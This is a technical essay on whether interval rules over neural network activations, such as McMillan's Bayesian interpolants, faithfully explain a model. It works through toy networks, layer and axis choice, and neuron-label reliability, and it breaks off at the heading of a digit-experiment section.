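# Interval rules on neural network activations as explanations, and whether they are faithful to the model

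## What an interval rule on activations says, and what would make it faithful

An interval rule explains a neural network's output by putting bounds on activations inside the network. Suppose a network that reads handwritten digits classifies an image as a 7. The explanation could be that unit 42 of the second layer had an activation of at most 0.2, unit 76 had an activation of at least 3.5, and the network nearly always outputs 7 when both conditions hold. *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences* (McMillan, 2020) introduces the idea with this example and gives the rule a precision of 0.95, meaning that the network outputs 7 on 95% of the inputs that satisfy it.

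Rules like this came out of formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving programs correct. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Gopinath, Converse and colleagues looked for conditions inside a network that a solver could prove sufficient for a given output. McMillan started from the Craig interpolant, which in automated reasoning is an intermediate fact that follows from the premise and is enough to imply the conclusion. Interval rules are attractive because they are short and exact, and anyone with access to the network can check them against new inputs. But high precision does little to show that a rule describes what the network computes, rather than something that tends to accompany the output.

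### Layers, units and activations

A neural network is a function computed in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before and turns it into a new list, with one unit producing each number. The unit multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The usual choice is the ReLU, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the unit's activation on that input. The weights are fixed after training, so the activations vary only with the input. In a classifier, the last layer gives one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

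McMillan's digit network takes in 784 pixels. Its second layer has 18,928 units, which a pooling layer reduces to 4,732, followed by a layer of 128 and an output layer of 10. An interval rule can bound any of these units. A unit can be any scalar inside the network whose value can be read for each input, such as a neuron or a feature that a second model has learned to extract from the activations.

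### The rule and its box

Write $h_i(x)$ for the activation of unit $i$ on input $x$, and $f(x)$ for the network's output. An interval rule picks a set $S$ of units, gives each a lower bound $l_i$ and an upper bound $u_i$, and pairs them with an output $y$:

$$l_i \le h_i(x) \le u_i \ \text{ for every } i \in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(x)=y.$$

Either bound may be missing, as in McMillan's example, where each unit has only one. The box $B$ of the rule is the set of activation vectors that satisfy it:

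$$B=\{\,h : l_i \le h_i \le u_i \ \text{ for every } i \in S\,\}.$$

Units outside $S$ can take any value. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025), a paper about a tool that extracts such rules, points out that the rule's region is convex in the layer's activation space but corresponds to a union of convex regions in input space. Two inputs in the same box can therefore look quite different. The 2019 paper used a coarser form, the activation pattern, which records only whether each unit is on (above zero), off or unconstrained.

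Two numbers describe how a rule does on a given distribution of inputs:

$$\text{precision}=P\big(f(x)=y \mid h(x)\in B\big),\qquad \text{recall}=P\big(h(x)\in B \mid f(x)=y\big).$$

Precision is the share of inputs in the box that get the stated output. Recall is the share of inputs with that output that fall in the box. Both compare the rule with the network's output, not the correct label, so a rule can have perfect precision even if the network's output is wrong for inputs in the box.

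A local rule explains the prediction on one input $x_0$, so it must satisfy $h(x_0)\in B$ and $f(x_0)=y$. It can explain that prediction even if its recall is low. A global rule is meant to describe the network on a whole class or on all inputs, usually with several boxes $B_1,\dots,B_k$ for one output, so the recall of their union, $P(h(x)\in B_1\cup\dots\cup B_k \mid f(x)=y)$, is important.

Feature attribution, the more familiar kind of explanation, gives each input feature or unit a number for its influence on the output. These numbers rank the influences on a prediction, but they do not identify a set of inputs that share that prediction.

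### Three claims that look alike

Someone who proposes an interval rule may be claiming that it holds on the data, that it holds for every possible input, or that the network uses the rule's units to reach its answer. These claims are easy to confuse, but a network with three hidden units is enough to show that they differ.

The network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and the hidden units are

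$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\qquad b=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2),\qquad c=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-0.6).$$

The score is $a-0.5$, and the answer is "yes" when the score is positive. So the network computes $b$ and $c$ and then does nothing with them. Suppose also that in all the available data $x_2$ equals $x_1$, as it would if two sensors recorded the same quantity, and that the values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Here are three rules for "yes":

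| Rule | Precision on the data | Recall on the data | True for every input? | Does the score depend on the unit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ at least 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | no | no |
| $c$ at least 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 | yes | no |
| $a$ at least 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | yes | yes |

The input (0.8, 0.8) gives $a=0.8$, $b=0.8$ and $c=0.2$. This input satisfies all three rules, so any of them could serve as the local rule for its prediction.

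The rule "$b$ at least 0.6" can fail when the two inputs differ. At (0.2, 0.9) the rule applies, but the score is −0.3 and the answer is "no". If inputs came evenly from the whole square, the rule's precision would fall from 1 to 0.5, which is the overall share of "yes" answers, so $b$ would carry no information about the answer. More data of the original kind would not reveal this, because $a$ and $b$ are always equal in that data. Every bound on $b$ therefore has the same precision and recall as the same bound on $a$, and a procedure that uses only activations and outputs cannot distinguish between the two rules. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026) describes the same problem for feature attribution, where several explanations fit the local behaviour equally well when features correlate, and at most one of them corresponds to the model's reasoning.

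The rule "$c$ at least 0.1" is odder. If $c$ is at least 0.1, then $x_1$ must be at least 0.7, so $a$ is at least 0.7 and the score is at least 0.2. No input in the square violates the rule, and a solver could prove this. Yet deleting $c$ from the network would change no answer. The rule is true because $x_1$ drives both $c$ and $a$, which is a fact about the step into the hidden layer, not about anything after it.

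The box contains the vector $a=0$, $b=0$, $c=0.1$, which no input can produce, and the last step of the network gives −0.5, a "no", from that vector. For the box of "$a$ at least 0.6", the last step gives "yes" from every point, whether or not an input can produce it.

Even the rule about $a$ is incomplete. The network switches at 0.5, but whoever wrote the rule chose 0.6, so the rule misses inputs between 0.5 and 0.6 and its recall is 0.8 instead of 1. A rule can also name the right unit and still be false. "$a$ at least 0.3" has a precision of only about 0.71 on the data, because inputs between 0.3 and 0.5 satisfy it and get "no". Whether a rule is true for every input is therefore independent of whether the network uses the unit it names, and a good explanation must meet both conditions.

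Gopinath, Converse and colleagues formalize the first two claims. Ideally, they would like to show that $\forall X: \sigma(X) \Rightarrow P(F(X))$, where $\sigma$ is the pattern, $F$ the network and $P$ the desired property of the output. For large networks, where a proof may be out of reach, they suggest requiring only that the conditional probability of $P(F(X))$ given $\sigma(X)$ be above some threshold, which is a claim about precision. Neither formula covers whether the network uses the pattern to produce its output.

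They do require patterns to be minimal, meaning that removing any unit makes the pattern invalid, and this helps a little. It would remove the second condition from "$a$ at least 0.6 and $b$ at least 0.3". But it would keep "$c$ at least 0.1", because without its only condition the rule would predict "yes" for every input, which is false.

Activation patterns record only whether each unit is on or off. Unit $a$ is on for every input with $x_1$ above zero, so "$a$ is on" is useless as a rule, whereas "$c$ is on" holds without exception. An explanation limited to on/off conditions would therefore rely on $c$, which has no effect on the network's output.

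### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is agreement between what an explanation predicts and what the network outputs. Faithfulness also requires the explanation to state correctly what in the network produces the output. None of the three rules in the table predicts a wrong answer on the data, but only the rule about $a$ could be faithful.

The literature does not separate the two words this neatly. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input, and they note that others call the same thing "fidelity". *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a paper on the explanations that language models give of their own answers, goes further in tying faithfulness to behaviour. It counts an explanation as faithful if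 it helps an observer predict the model on related inputs. On the small network, the rule about $b$ would fail this test, provided the related inputs include something like (0.45, 0.8), where $x_1$ has changed and $x_2$ has not. The rule about $c$ would never fail it, because that rule makes no wrong predictions.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a more useful distinction between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps match the model's internal steps. Formally, they define explanatory faithfulness as how closely the activations the explanation gives at each layer match the model's own over a data distribution. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional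 Interpretability*, adopt this definition and stress that faithfulness is relative to a distribution and may be approximate.

This does not quite fit interval rules, which are not step-by-step algorithms. A rule constrains some units of one layer and leaves the rest unconstrained, so we can ask at most whether the network itself takes the step from those units to the output.

The definition itself also has a gap. An explanation of the small network could compute $a$, $b$ and $c$ as usual, then take $b-0.5$ as the score. On the data, its activations match the network's exactly at every layer, including the output. It therefore meets the definition of perfect faithfulness over that distribution, even though it is wrong about which unit matters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi surely do not intend this, since they write that agreeing outputs are not enough when the algorithms differ. But comparing activations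 cannot reveal the difference on data where $a$ and $b$ are equal.

Gauderis and colleagues propose what looks like the right fix. They compare the explanation with the model one component at a time, and they observe that comparing them on naturally occurring data measures only observational alignment, while comparing them on interventional data, where someone has set activations by hand, measures causal faithfulness. For example, if someone sets $a$ to 0.2 and $b$ to 0.9, the two candidate scores are −0.3 and 0.4.

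In the small network, a unit either feeds the score or does not. In a trained network, nearly every unit has some weight into the next layer, so how much the network uses a unit is a matter of degree and depends on the input and on the comparison one makes. Shanklin and colleagues discuss two standard measures for explanations that select input features. An explanation does well on sufficiency if the prediction holds when only the selected features are kept, and well on comprehensiveness if the prediction weakens when they are removed. The two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and the choice between them has to depend on what the explanation claims.

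The same thing can happen with units. Let the score be $\max(a,a')-0.5$, where $a'$ is an exact copy of $a$. Zeroing either unit while keeping the other leaves a "yes" unchanged. A rule about $a$ is then faithful as a claim that a high $a$ is enough for the answer, but unfaithful as a claim that the answer needed $a$. Since an interval rule has the form of a sufficient condition, the first claim is arguably the fair one to test, though readers of explanations will often conclude that the answer needed $a$.

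McMillan's Bayesian interpolants are rules over intermediate units that hold on the input and predict the output with a set probability. He learns them from a sample of inputs. He calls such a rule "a statistical explanation, not a causal explanation", and adds that its units might merely correlate with the output and have no logical connection to it. He says this is not an issue for someone who wants confidence in the prediction and does not care how the network arrived at it. That seems right, but calling the rules non-causal sits awkwardly with part of his reason for counting them as explanations, which is that their variables are "causally intermediate" between input and output. In the small network, $b$ and $c$ are also between input and output, and a unit's place in a middle layer shows that the input affects it but not that it affects anything itself.

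Real networks have units like $c$ too. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers, image networks that carry a separate vector for each image patch, on a counting task. In the final layers, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) could accurately predict the number of objects from the vectors of patches that contained objects, but those vectors had no causal influence on the model's output. In the middle layers, the object vectors did influence the output, although the probe could barely predict the count from them.

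*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports something similar for learned features in a language model. The model's true-or-false answer was sensitive to some of the features that a probe relied on. Removing those features flipped the answer substantially more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on. This suggests that many of the probe's features carried information the probe could read but did not cause the model's answer.

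*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, places probing among the methods that find where relevant information resides but do not show how computations produce behaviour. An interval rule is not a probe, but one learned from recorded activations and outputs belongs in the same category. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about verbal labels for internal features. Testing how well a label predicts a feature's activations cannot separate what the feature does from what merely correlates with it. The paper points to intervention as an independent check, which means changing the internal state and seeing whether the output changes with it.

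## Choosing the layer, the units and the form of the conditions

Before learning an interval rule, someone has to choose which layer to read, which scalars in it to treat as units, and what kind of bounds to allow. The learning procedure cannot correct a bad choice. A rule learned in the wrong layer can be precise and faithful but explain very little. If the units are wrong, a computation may seem to have no short rule even though it has one.

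### Early or late layers

A rule about a middle layer covers only how the network turns that layer's activations into an output, not how it computes those activations from the input. An early layer's activations are easy to trace back to the input, but a few bounds on them rarely determine the output because most of the network's computation comes later. A few bounds on a late layer constrain the output more, but the rule then leaves out most of the computation.

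McMillan used his digit network's pooling layer, which is near the input. Each unit in it depends on a patch of 4 × 4 pixels, so a rule about three units also picks out three places in the image. Gopinath and colleagues prefer fully connected layers close to the output because they expect these layers to contain the logic behind the decision. Their digit network ends in two such layers, with 32 and 10 units.

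| Rule for digit | Layer | Conditions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (McMillan, average) | pooling, 4,732 units | 3.2 thresholds | 98.2% | 12.3% |
| 2 (Gopinath and colleagues) | second to last, 32 units | 15 on/off states | 94.7% | 18.4% |
| 5 (Gopinath and colleagues) | last, 10 units | 12 thresholds | 100% | 78.2% |

This is a loose comparison, since the rules concern two networks and three digits, and McMillan's figures are averages over rules made for single images. Still, the rule on the last layer looks much the best. These are its bounds:

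| Unit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | ≤ 888.6 | ≤ 1237 | ≤ 981.6 | ≤ 1778.3 | ≤ 1742.2 | > 2202.6 | ≤ 1197.4 | ≤ 1388.8 | ≤ 1232.2 | ≤ 2664 |

The other two conditions are a looser upper bound on unit 9, which is redundant, and a lower bound of −2222.5 on unit 3.

These ten units are almost certainly the class scores, although Gopinath and colleagues do not say so outright. The units form the last dense layer of a network that sorts images into ten digits, with one unit per digit. The bounds run into the thousands, so the activations cannot be probabilities and are most likely raw scores.

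Inside the box, the score for 5 is above 2202.6, and every other score except the one for 9 is at most 1778.3. So the only other possible answer is 9, and only if its score is between 2202.6 and 2664. The rule nearly restates the output, because it attributes the answer "5" to a high score for 5 and lower scores for the others.

Even the missing 22% of recall does little to explain how the network recognises a 5. The box misses images where 5 has the highest score, but that score is lower, or another digit's score is higher, than the box allows. The condition "score 5 is the highest" would include these images and have perfect precision and recall, but a box can't express it because it can only compare each unit with a constant, not with another unit.

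This rule is about as faithful as a rule can be, because the scores produce the answer. But it is a poor explanation, because all the computation that recognises a 5 happens before the layer the rule describes. Anyone who chooses the layer by precision and recall alone will tend to choose this one.

A layer can also be too early for useful rules. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), Haider, Rizwan and colleagues recorded how language models' activations vary with the class of a text, such as its news category. In the early layers of GPT-2, a 12-layer model, the activations for different classes overlap heavily, and distinct ranges begin to form only around layers 5 and 6. A bound on one early unit would therefore do little to separate the classes. The sensible choice is probably the earliest layer at which short rules still predict well. McMillan also adds a second rule, about pixels, to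 explain the rule about the pooling layer.

### On/off states, thresholds and intervals

On/off states suit ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative, but they don't record how active a unit is. That is why "$a$ is on" was useless as a rule for the three-unit network. For units that routinely take both signs, zero is not a natural boundary between off and on.

A one-sided threshold requires a unit's activation to be above or below a value chosen from the data. McMillan chose this form because it is easy to compute and understand, and Gopinath and colleagues extended their tool from on/off states to thresholds. A threshold cannot isolate a middle range of activations, but often a rule does not need to. For example, if the layer feeds directly into the scores of two classes, the difference between the scores is a weighted sum of the activations. Raising a given unit's activation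 therefore always favours the same class, so one bound per unit is enough.

With three classes, a single threshold on a unit may not be enough. Suppose a single unit with activation $h$ produces the scores $1-h$, $0.5$ and $h-1$. The second class has the highest score when $h$ is between 0.5 and 1.5, so describing it takes both a lower and an upper bound. In earlier layers, a middle range can matter even with two classes, because nonlinear steps follow.

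Some units in trained networks do seem to respond to different things at different activation levels. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe a unit near the end of ResNet-50, an image classifier, that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A rule that requires a high activation would capture only the snow and skiing. They also set each unit to zero and measured the change in the network's accuracy and loss on 50,000 images. The 100 images that activate a unit most account for only about 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% of images account for 31%. High activations matter more than average ones, but most of a unit's effect comes from activations below the top 10%.

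Haider and colleagues make the broader claim that a neuron can serve different concepts in different ranges. For each neuron and class, they compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the activations on texts of that class, and assign the class the range

$$[\mu-2.5\sigma,\ \mu+2.5\sigma].$$

For one neuron in Llama-3.2-3B, a language model from Meta, business news texts in the middle of the activation range tend to cover core business topics, while those near the low end lean towards world news and those near the high end towards technology. This evidence is weak because the researchers had another language model identify the themes and told it which part of the range each text came from.

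Within a class, the activations of over 90% of Llama's neurons were close to normally distributed on every dataset tested. This supports using a single interval per neuron, because a class whose activations fell into several separate ranges would need several intervals.

But the range they compute is not yet an interval rule, because the formula does nothing to exclude other classes. If the class's activations are normally distributed, the range contains about 99% of them, so its recall is high by construction. If two equally common classes have the same spread and their means are one standard deviation apart, the range for one class also contains 93% of the other, and its precision is about 0.51, barely better than guessing. If the means are four standard deviations apart, the precision is about 0.94.

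Real classes often overlap a lot. The abstract's phrase "minimal overlap" is fair for BERT, an older language model, on encyclopedia articles, where 86% of the pairwise comparisons between classes show an overlap below 25%. For Llama on texts labelled by emotion, only 4% of comparisons are below 25%, and 42% are above 75%. With that much overlap, a usable rule would have to combine many units or accept low recall.

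The ranges have some causal support, since zeroing units only when their activations fell within the target class's range reduced accuracy on other classes less than zeroing them regardless of their activation. In GPT-2 on encyclopedia articles, accuracy on the other classes fell by 1.5 points instead of 15.4. In Llama, it still fell by 66 points, compared with 91.

Two-sided intervals can express everything that the simpler forms can, but each extra bound is another number to fit and shrinks the box. It seems reasonable to start with thresholds and add the second bound only where it raises precision on new inputs.

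### A box depends on its axes

All these forms bound one unit at a time, so they depend on which directions in the layer count as units. Suppose that a layer has two units with activations $h_1$ and $h_2$, and that the rest of the network answers "yes" exactly when both are between −1 and 1. A box describes this perfectly. Now replace the two units with

$$h_1'=\frac{h_1+h_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad h_2'=\frac{h_2-h_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

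This rotates the plane by 45 degrees. Write the rotation as $h'=Rh$, and let $W$ be the weights of the next layer. If we change these weights to $W'=WR^{\top}$, the next layer receives

$$W'h'=WR^{\top}Rh=Wh,$$

because $R^{\top}$ undoes $R$. Every later activation and every answer stays the same, so the two networks compute the same function. But in the new units, the "yes" region is the set where $|h_1'|+|h_2'|\le\sqrt2$, a square standing on one corner.

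No box matches that square. The smallest box around it spans $-\sqrt2$ to $\sqrt2$ on each unit and has twice the square's area, so its precision is 0.5 if inputs are spread evenly over the plane. Under the same assumption, the largest box inside the square has half the square's area and a recall of 0.5. The rotated network behaves exactly as the original does, but someone who studied only the rotated one might conclude that no simple rule describes it.

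The original axes are arguably special for activations taken just after a ReLU, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, and rotating its inputs generally gives a different result from rotating its outputs. The scale of each neuron is still arbitrary. If we double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, the network's function does not change, but the condition "at least 3.5" becomes "at least 7". The thresholds in a rule are therefore meaningful only relative to the other values that the neuron takes.

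Haider and colleagues work with a different kind of neuron, the entries of the hidden state vectors that a transformer passes from layer to layer. Later layers use these vectors mostly through weight matrices, so rotating the vectors would barely change the model's output if the matrices and normalisation steps were adjusted to match. This gives little reason to prefer the entries over other axes, and their near-normal distributions do not settle the question. Sums of many small contributions tend towards a normal distribution, so most other directions in the same space would probably look similar.

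One response is to learn the directions from data. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train on the recorded activations of a layer. It turns an activation vector $h$ into a longer list of features $z$ and then tries to rebuild $h$ from them:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d z+b_d.$$

In the standard version, training minimises $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j |z_j|$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second pushes most features to zero on any given input. This is meant to make each remaining feature stand for one recognisable thing.

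A condition such as "feature 12 is at least 2" bounds a weighted sum of neurons, so a box over features can have slanted edges in the space of neurons. Such a box could describe the tilted square exactly if the autoencoder had learned the right directions. Rotating the layer isn't a problem either, because we can rotate $W_e$ and $W_d$ to match and get the same features with the same training loss.

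This removes the dependence on the layer's axes, but the rule now depends on the autoencoder. Haider and colleagues list the known problems: dead, duplicate and missing features, and results that change with the random starting weights. They also found that zeroing a feature only within a range of its values does less collateral damage than zeroing it entirely, which suggests that a learned feature can encode several concepts too. The original network computes with $h$ and does not use $z$, so a precise rule about features does not establish whether they affect the output.

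### What a label for a unit can support

"Unit 42 is at most 0.2" means nothing to a reader who does not know what unit 42 responds to, so people usually give the unit a label, such as "horizontal stroke", and read the rule in those terms. A label can easily be good enough for reading bounds in one direction but not the other. Reading "unit 42 is high" as "there is a horizontal stroke" requires the stroke to be present on nearly all inputs where the unit is high. For "unit 42 is low" to mean "there is no horizontal stroke", the unit must be high on nearly all inputs that contain one.

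McMillan found a similar problem. Some units in his rules looked like edge or line detectors, but the rules used them in dark regions of the image, where there was nothing to detect. Labelling methods that use only the inputs with the highest activations have the same weakness, because those inputs show little about what a low or middling activation means. For example, CLIP-Dissect finds labels with the help of a model that matches images to text, and the version that Oikarinen and Weng examined uses the top 100 images.

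The most careful treatment of how far to trust a label is by Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. In their set-up, a method has a finite set $C$ of candidate concepts and a sample of $n$ inputs, and it picks the concept most similar to the unit's activation on that sample. Similarity can be accuracy, precision, recall or several other measures. They prove that if the sample is independent and comes from the true distribution, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every measured similarity is within $r$ of its true value. For accuracy,

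$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The chosen label is then at most $2r$ worse than the best one in the set. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and $\delta=0.05$, $2r$ is about 0.05. For precision, $n$ counts only the images where the unit is on. If the unit is on for 5% of the images, $2r$ grows to about 0.21, which is too loose to separate similar labels.

The theorem compares the label with other candidates, and even the best candidate may describe the unit poorly. In one of their simulations, the unit is on for 5% of inputs and the concept is present in 0.1%. The two agree on 95% of inputs because the unit is usually off and the concept usually absent, but the concept is present in fewer than 2% of the inputs where the unit is on. Accuracy converged faster than the other measures in this simulation, but when a concept is rare, high accuracy is almost no evidence for the label.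 *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts many of the competing measures into one framework and proposes sanity checks for them.

Yan and colleagues also measured how stable the labels were. They drew 100 new samples from the same dataset with replacement, labelled each unit again on every sample, and counted how often its most common label appeared. For CLIP-Dissect, the average was between 51% and 67% on three image networks. For NetDissect, which compares activations with image regions marked by people, the average ranged from 28% to 91%. If each unit keeps its label in 67% of samples and the labels vary independently, a rule about three units would keep all three labels in about 30% of samples.

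They propose reporting a set of likely labels instead of one, and give a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right label. The bound assumes that the right label is among the candidates and beats all others by a fixed margin. The proof also treats the 100 samples as independent, but they all come from one dataset and share its quirks, so the real guarantee is probably weaker.

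Yan and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between the label and the unit's activations, which is closer to fidelity as the term is used here. Their opening example is a chest X-ray model with a unit that seems to represent lung opacity but responds to markings specific to a hospital. If the opacity and the markings always occur together in the dataset, resampling it will not show which one the unit responds to.

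Evidence also supports Šekrst and Geld's warning that a label can fit a unit's activations but miss what the unit does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in a language model by intervening on the neurons those labels picked out. On most tasks, this had about the same effect as intervening on randomly chosen neurons, and only labels about numerical expressions did better. Methods have improved since, but a readable rule still needs separate evidence for its bounds and for the labels on its units.

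## Learning a rule for one prediction

Given a layer, a set of units and a form for the conditions, McMillan's method chooses which few units to bound and where to put the bounds. It does this for a single prediction, using only activations and outputs recorded on a sample of inputs. The method adapts an idea from logic to statistics, but drops the part that connected an explanation to the computation it explains.

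### From Craig interpolants to Bayesian interpolants

If a premise $A$ implies a conclusion $B$, a Craig interpolant is a statement $I$ such that $A$ implies $I$, $I$ implies $B$, and $I$ mentions only variables shared by $A$ and $B$. For example, let $A$ be "$x=3$ and $y=x+1$" and let $B$ be "$y>0$ or $z=0$". The only shared variable is $y$, and "$y>0$" is an interpolant. So is "$y=4$", but "$y>0$" is more useful because it would also hold for many other values of $x$. McMillan had earlier used interpolants to find facts about the intermediate states of one run of a program and extend them into a proof about all runs. He wants explanations of networks to generalise in the same way, so they should be simple and leave out anything irrelevant to the conclusion.

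This definition can be applied to the three-unit network, where the score is $a-0.5$ and the units $b$ and $c$ have no effect. The premise is that both inputs are 0.8 and that the equations for the hidden units hold. The conclusion is that $a-0.5$ is positive. Only $a$ occurs in both, so an interpolant can mention only $a$. The rule "$a$ at least 0.6" qualifies, and the rules about $b$ and $c$ do not. Giving $c$ a tiny weight in the score would make it a shared variable, but "$c$ at least 0.1" would still fail, because a high $c$ does not imply a positive score when $a$ can take any value. An exact interpolant at a hidden layer must guarantee the output through the later layers alone.

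The statistical version replaces implication with conditional probability. Let $A$ now be the statement that the input is $x_0$, let $B$ be the statement that the network outputs $y$, and let $V$ be the set of units that the rule may mention. A Bayesian interpolant is a rule $I$ over units in $V$ with

$$P(I\mid A)\ge\alpha,\qquad P(B\mid I)\ge\alpha.$$

The bound on $P(B\mid I)$ is a minimum precision. McMillan also defines a stricter kind of interpolant with a minimum recall,

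$$P(I\mid B)\ge\gamma.$$

For any $\alpha$ above zero, the condition on $P(I\mid A)$ requires only that $x_0$ satisfy the rule. The network is deterministic and $A$ fixes the whole input, so every activation is fixed and $P(I\mid A)$ is either 0 or 1.

The two probabilities are meant to form a kind of proof that leads from the input to the rule and from the rule to the output. If $A$ and $B$ were independent given $I$, they would give

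$$P(B\mid A)\ \ge\ P(I\mid A)\,P(B\mid I)\ \ge\ \alpha^2.$$

McMillan calls this independence assumption unwarranted and the proof "naive" for that reason. (He prints the left side as $P(A\mid B)$, which must be a slip.) For a single input, the calculation isn't needed. The network has already produced $y$ on $x_0$, so $P(B\mid A)=1$.

The bigger change is to the vocabulary. McMillan argues that premise and conclusion no longer need shared variables, because a probability distribution connects them. The user chooses a set of units that seem to lie between input and output. The *Introduction* in the documentation for nnitp, the tool that implements the method, calls these units "in some way intermediate". That wording is more accurate than the paper's "causally intermediate", because the definition no longer excludes $b$ or $c$.

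### Thresholds, search and the loop

In practice, the probabilities are frequencies in a dataset of recorded inputs, which must include $x_0$. Call the inputs on which the network outputs $y$ the class inputs. For each unit, the method computes two fractiles, which are thresholds that a given share of the class inputs satisfy. The lower fractile $L_i$ is the greatest value such that at least a share $\gamma$ of the class inputs have $h_i\ge L_i$. The upper fractile $U_i$ is the least value such that at least a share $\gamma$ have $h_i\le U_i$. If $x_0$ itself would violate one of these thresholds, the method loosens it until $x_0$ fits:

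$$l_i=\min\big(h_i(x_0),\,L_i\big),\qquad u_i=\max\big(h_i(x_0),\,U_i\big).$$

Each unit therefore contributes two candidate conditions, $h_i\ge l_i$ and $h_i\le u_i$. The method builds the rule from such candidates as follows:

1. Compute both candidates for every unit in $V$ and measure the precision of each.
2. Add the most precise candidate to the rule.
3. Discard every data point that does not satisfy the rule so far, and multiply $\gamma$ by a factor $\mu$ below 1.
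4. Stop if the rule's precision has reached $\alpha$ or the rule has a set maximum number of conditions. Otherwise, return to step 1 with the remaining data.

The search covers every unit, but for each one it tries only one threshold in each direction, the tightest that keeps $x_0$ and enough of the class. McMillan admits that this threshold may not be the most precise one, and relies on the fact that precision tends to rise as recall falls. If the loop stops because it ran out of conditions, the rule may not reach $\alpha$.

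A case with two units, whose activations are $u$ and $v$, is small enough to work by hand. The class inputs have $(u,v)$ equal to (5,1), (6,2), (7,2), (8,3) and (9,1), and the other inputs have (1,1), (2,2), (3,2), (6,7) and (7,8). We want to explain the prediction at (7,2), with $\alpha=0.95$, $\gamma=0.8$ and $\mu=0.75$.

In round one, a bound must keep at least four of the five class points. In round two, $\gamma$ is $0.8\times0.75=0.6$, so a bound must keep at least three of the four remaining class points.

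| Round | Candidate | Class points kept | Other points kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $u\ge6$ | 4 | 2 | 4/6 |
| 1 | $u\le8$ | 4 | 5 | 4/9 |
| 1 | $v\ge1$ | 5 | 5 | 5/10 |
| 1 | $v\le2$ | 4 | 3 | 4/7 |
| 2 | $u\ge7$ | 3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 2 | $u\le8$ | 3 | 2 | 3/5 |
| 2 | $v\ge2$ | 3 | 2 | 3/5 |
| 2 | $v\le2$ | 3 | 0 | 3/3 |

The search first picks $u\ge6$, which leaves the points (6,2), (7,2), (8,3), (9,1), (6,7) and (7,8). The precision is 4/6, which is below 0.95, so the search continues and adds $v\le2$. The final rule, "$u$ at least 6 and $v$ at most 2", has a precision of 3/3 and a recall of 3/5, since it misses (5,1) and (8,3).

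This rule is narrower than it has to be. Replacing $v\le2$ with $v\le3$ would also cover (8,3), giving a precision of 4/4 and a recall of 4/5. The search did not try that threshold because $v\le2$ was the tightest one allowed. If $\mu$ were 1, the second bound would have to keep all four remaining class points, and the search would find $v\le3$. Lowering $\gamma$ helps the loop reach its target precision in fewer steps, but here it reduced recall without improving precision.

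The example also shows that the explained input can have little effect on its rule. The point (7,2) lies inside every class threshold in both rounds, so the method never has to loosen a threshold to include it, and its own values don't set any part of its rule. The same settings give "$u\ge6$ and $v\le3$" for the input (8,3) and "$u\ge5$ and $v\le2$" for (5,1), each with a recall of 4/5. The most typical of the three inputs gets the narrowest rule. For such an input, the explanation describes the part of the class where the input falls.

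### What the search cannot see

The procedure doesn't use the network's weights, so it cannot distinguish $a$ from $b$ or $c$ in the three-unit network. With $\gamma=0.6$ and the input (0.8, 0.8), "$a$ at least 0.7", "$b$ at least 0.7" and "$c$ at least 0.1" tie for the best first condition, each with a precision of 1. The loop therefore stops after one condition, and the program's tie-breaking rule determines which unit the explanation names.

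The search can even select a unit that the network does not use. Suppose the score is the sum of ten activations minus a constant, and an eleventh unit, with no effect on the score, happens to equal that sum. The search picks the eleventh unit because a bound on it predicts the answer perfectly, while a bound on any one of the ten predicts it only roughly. McMillan seems aware of this, since he says that interpolants may suggest "more predictive features than the ones actually used". Such features could help in building a better predictor, but they are a serious problem when the goal is to understand how this network works.

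Another learning algorithm trained on the same data would not fix this. McMillan considered gradient-boosted trees and random forests, two standard methods that combine many decision trees, but rejected them for a different reason. They cannot be set to find the most precise rule of a given length and recall. He suggests that linear constraints could replace the single-unit bounds. These constraints would remove the dependence on the layer's axes but would be harder to read.

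### The digit experiment

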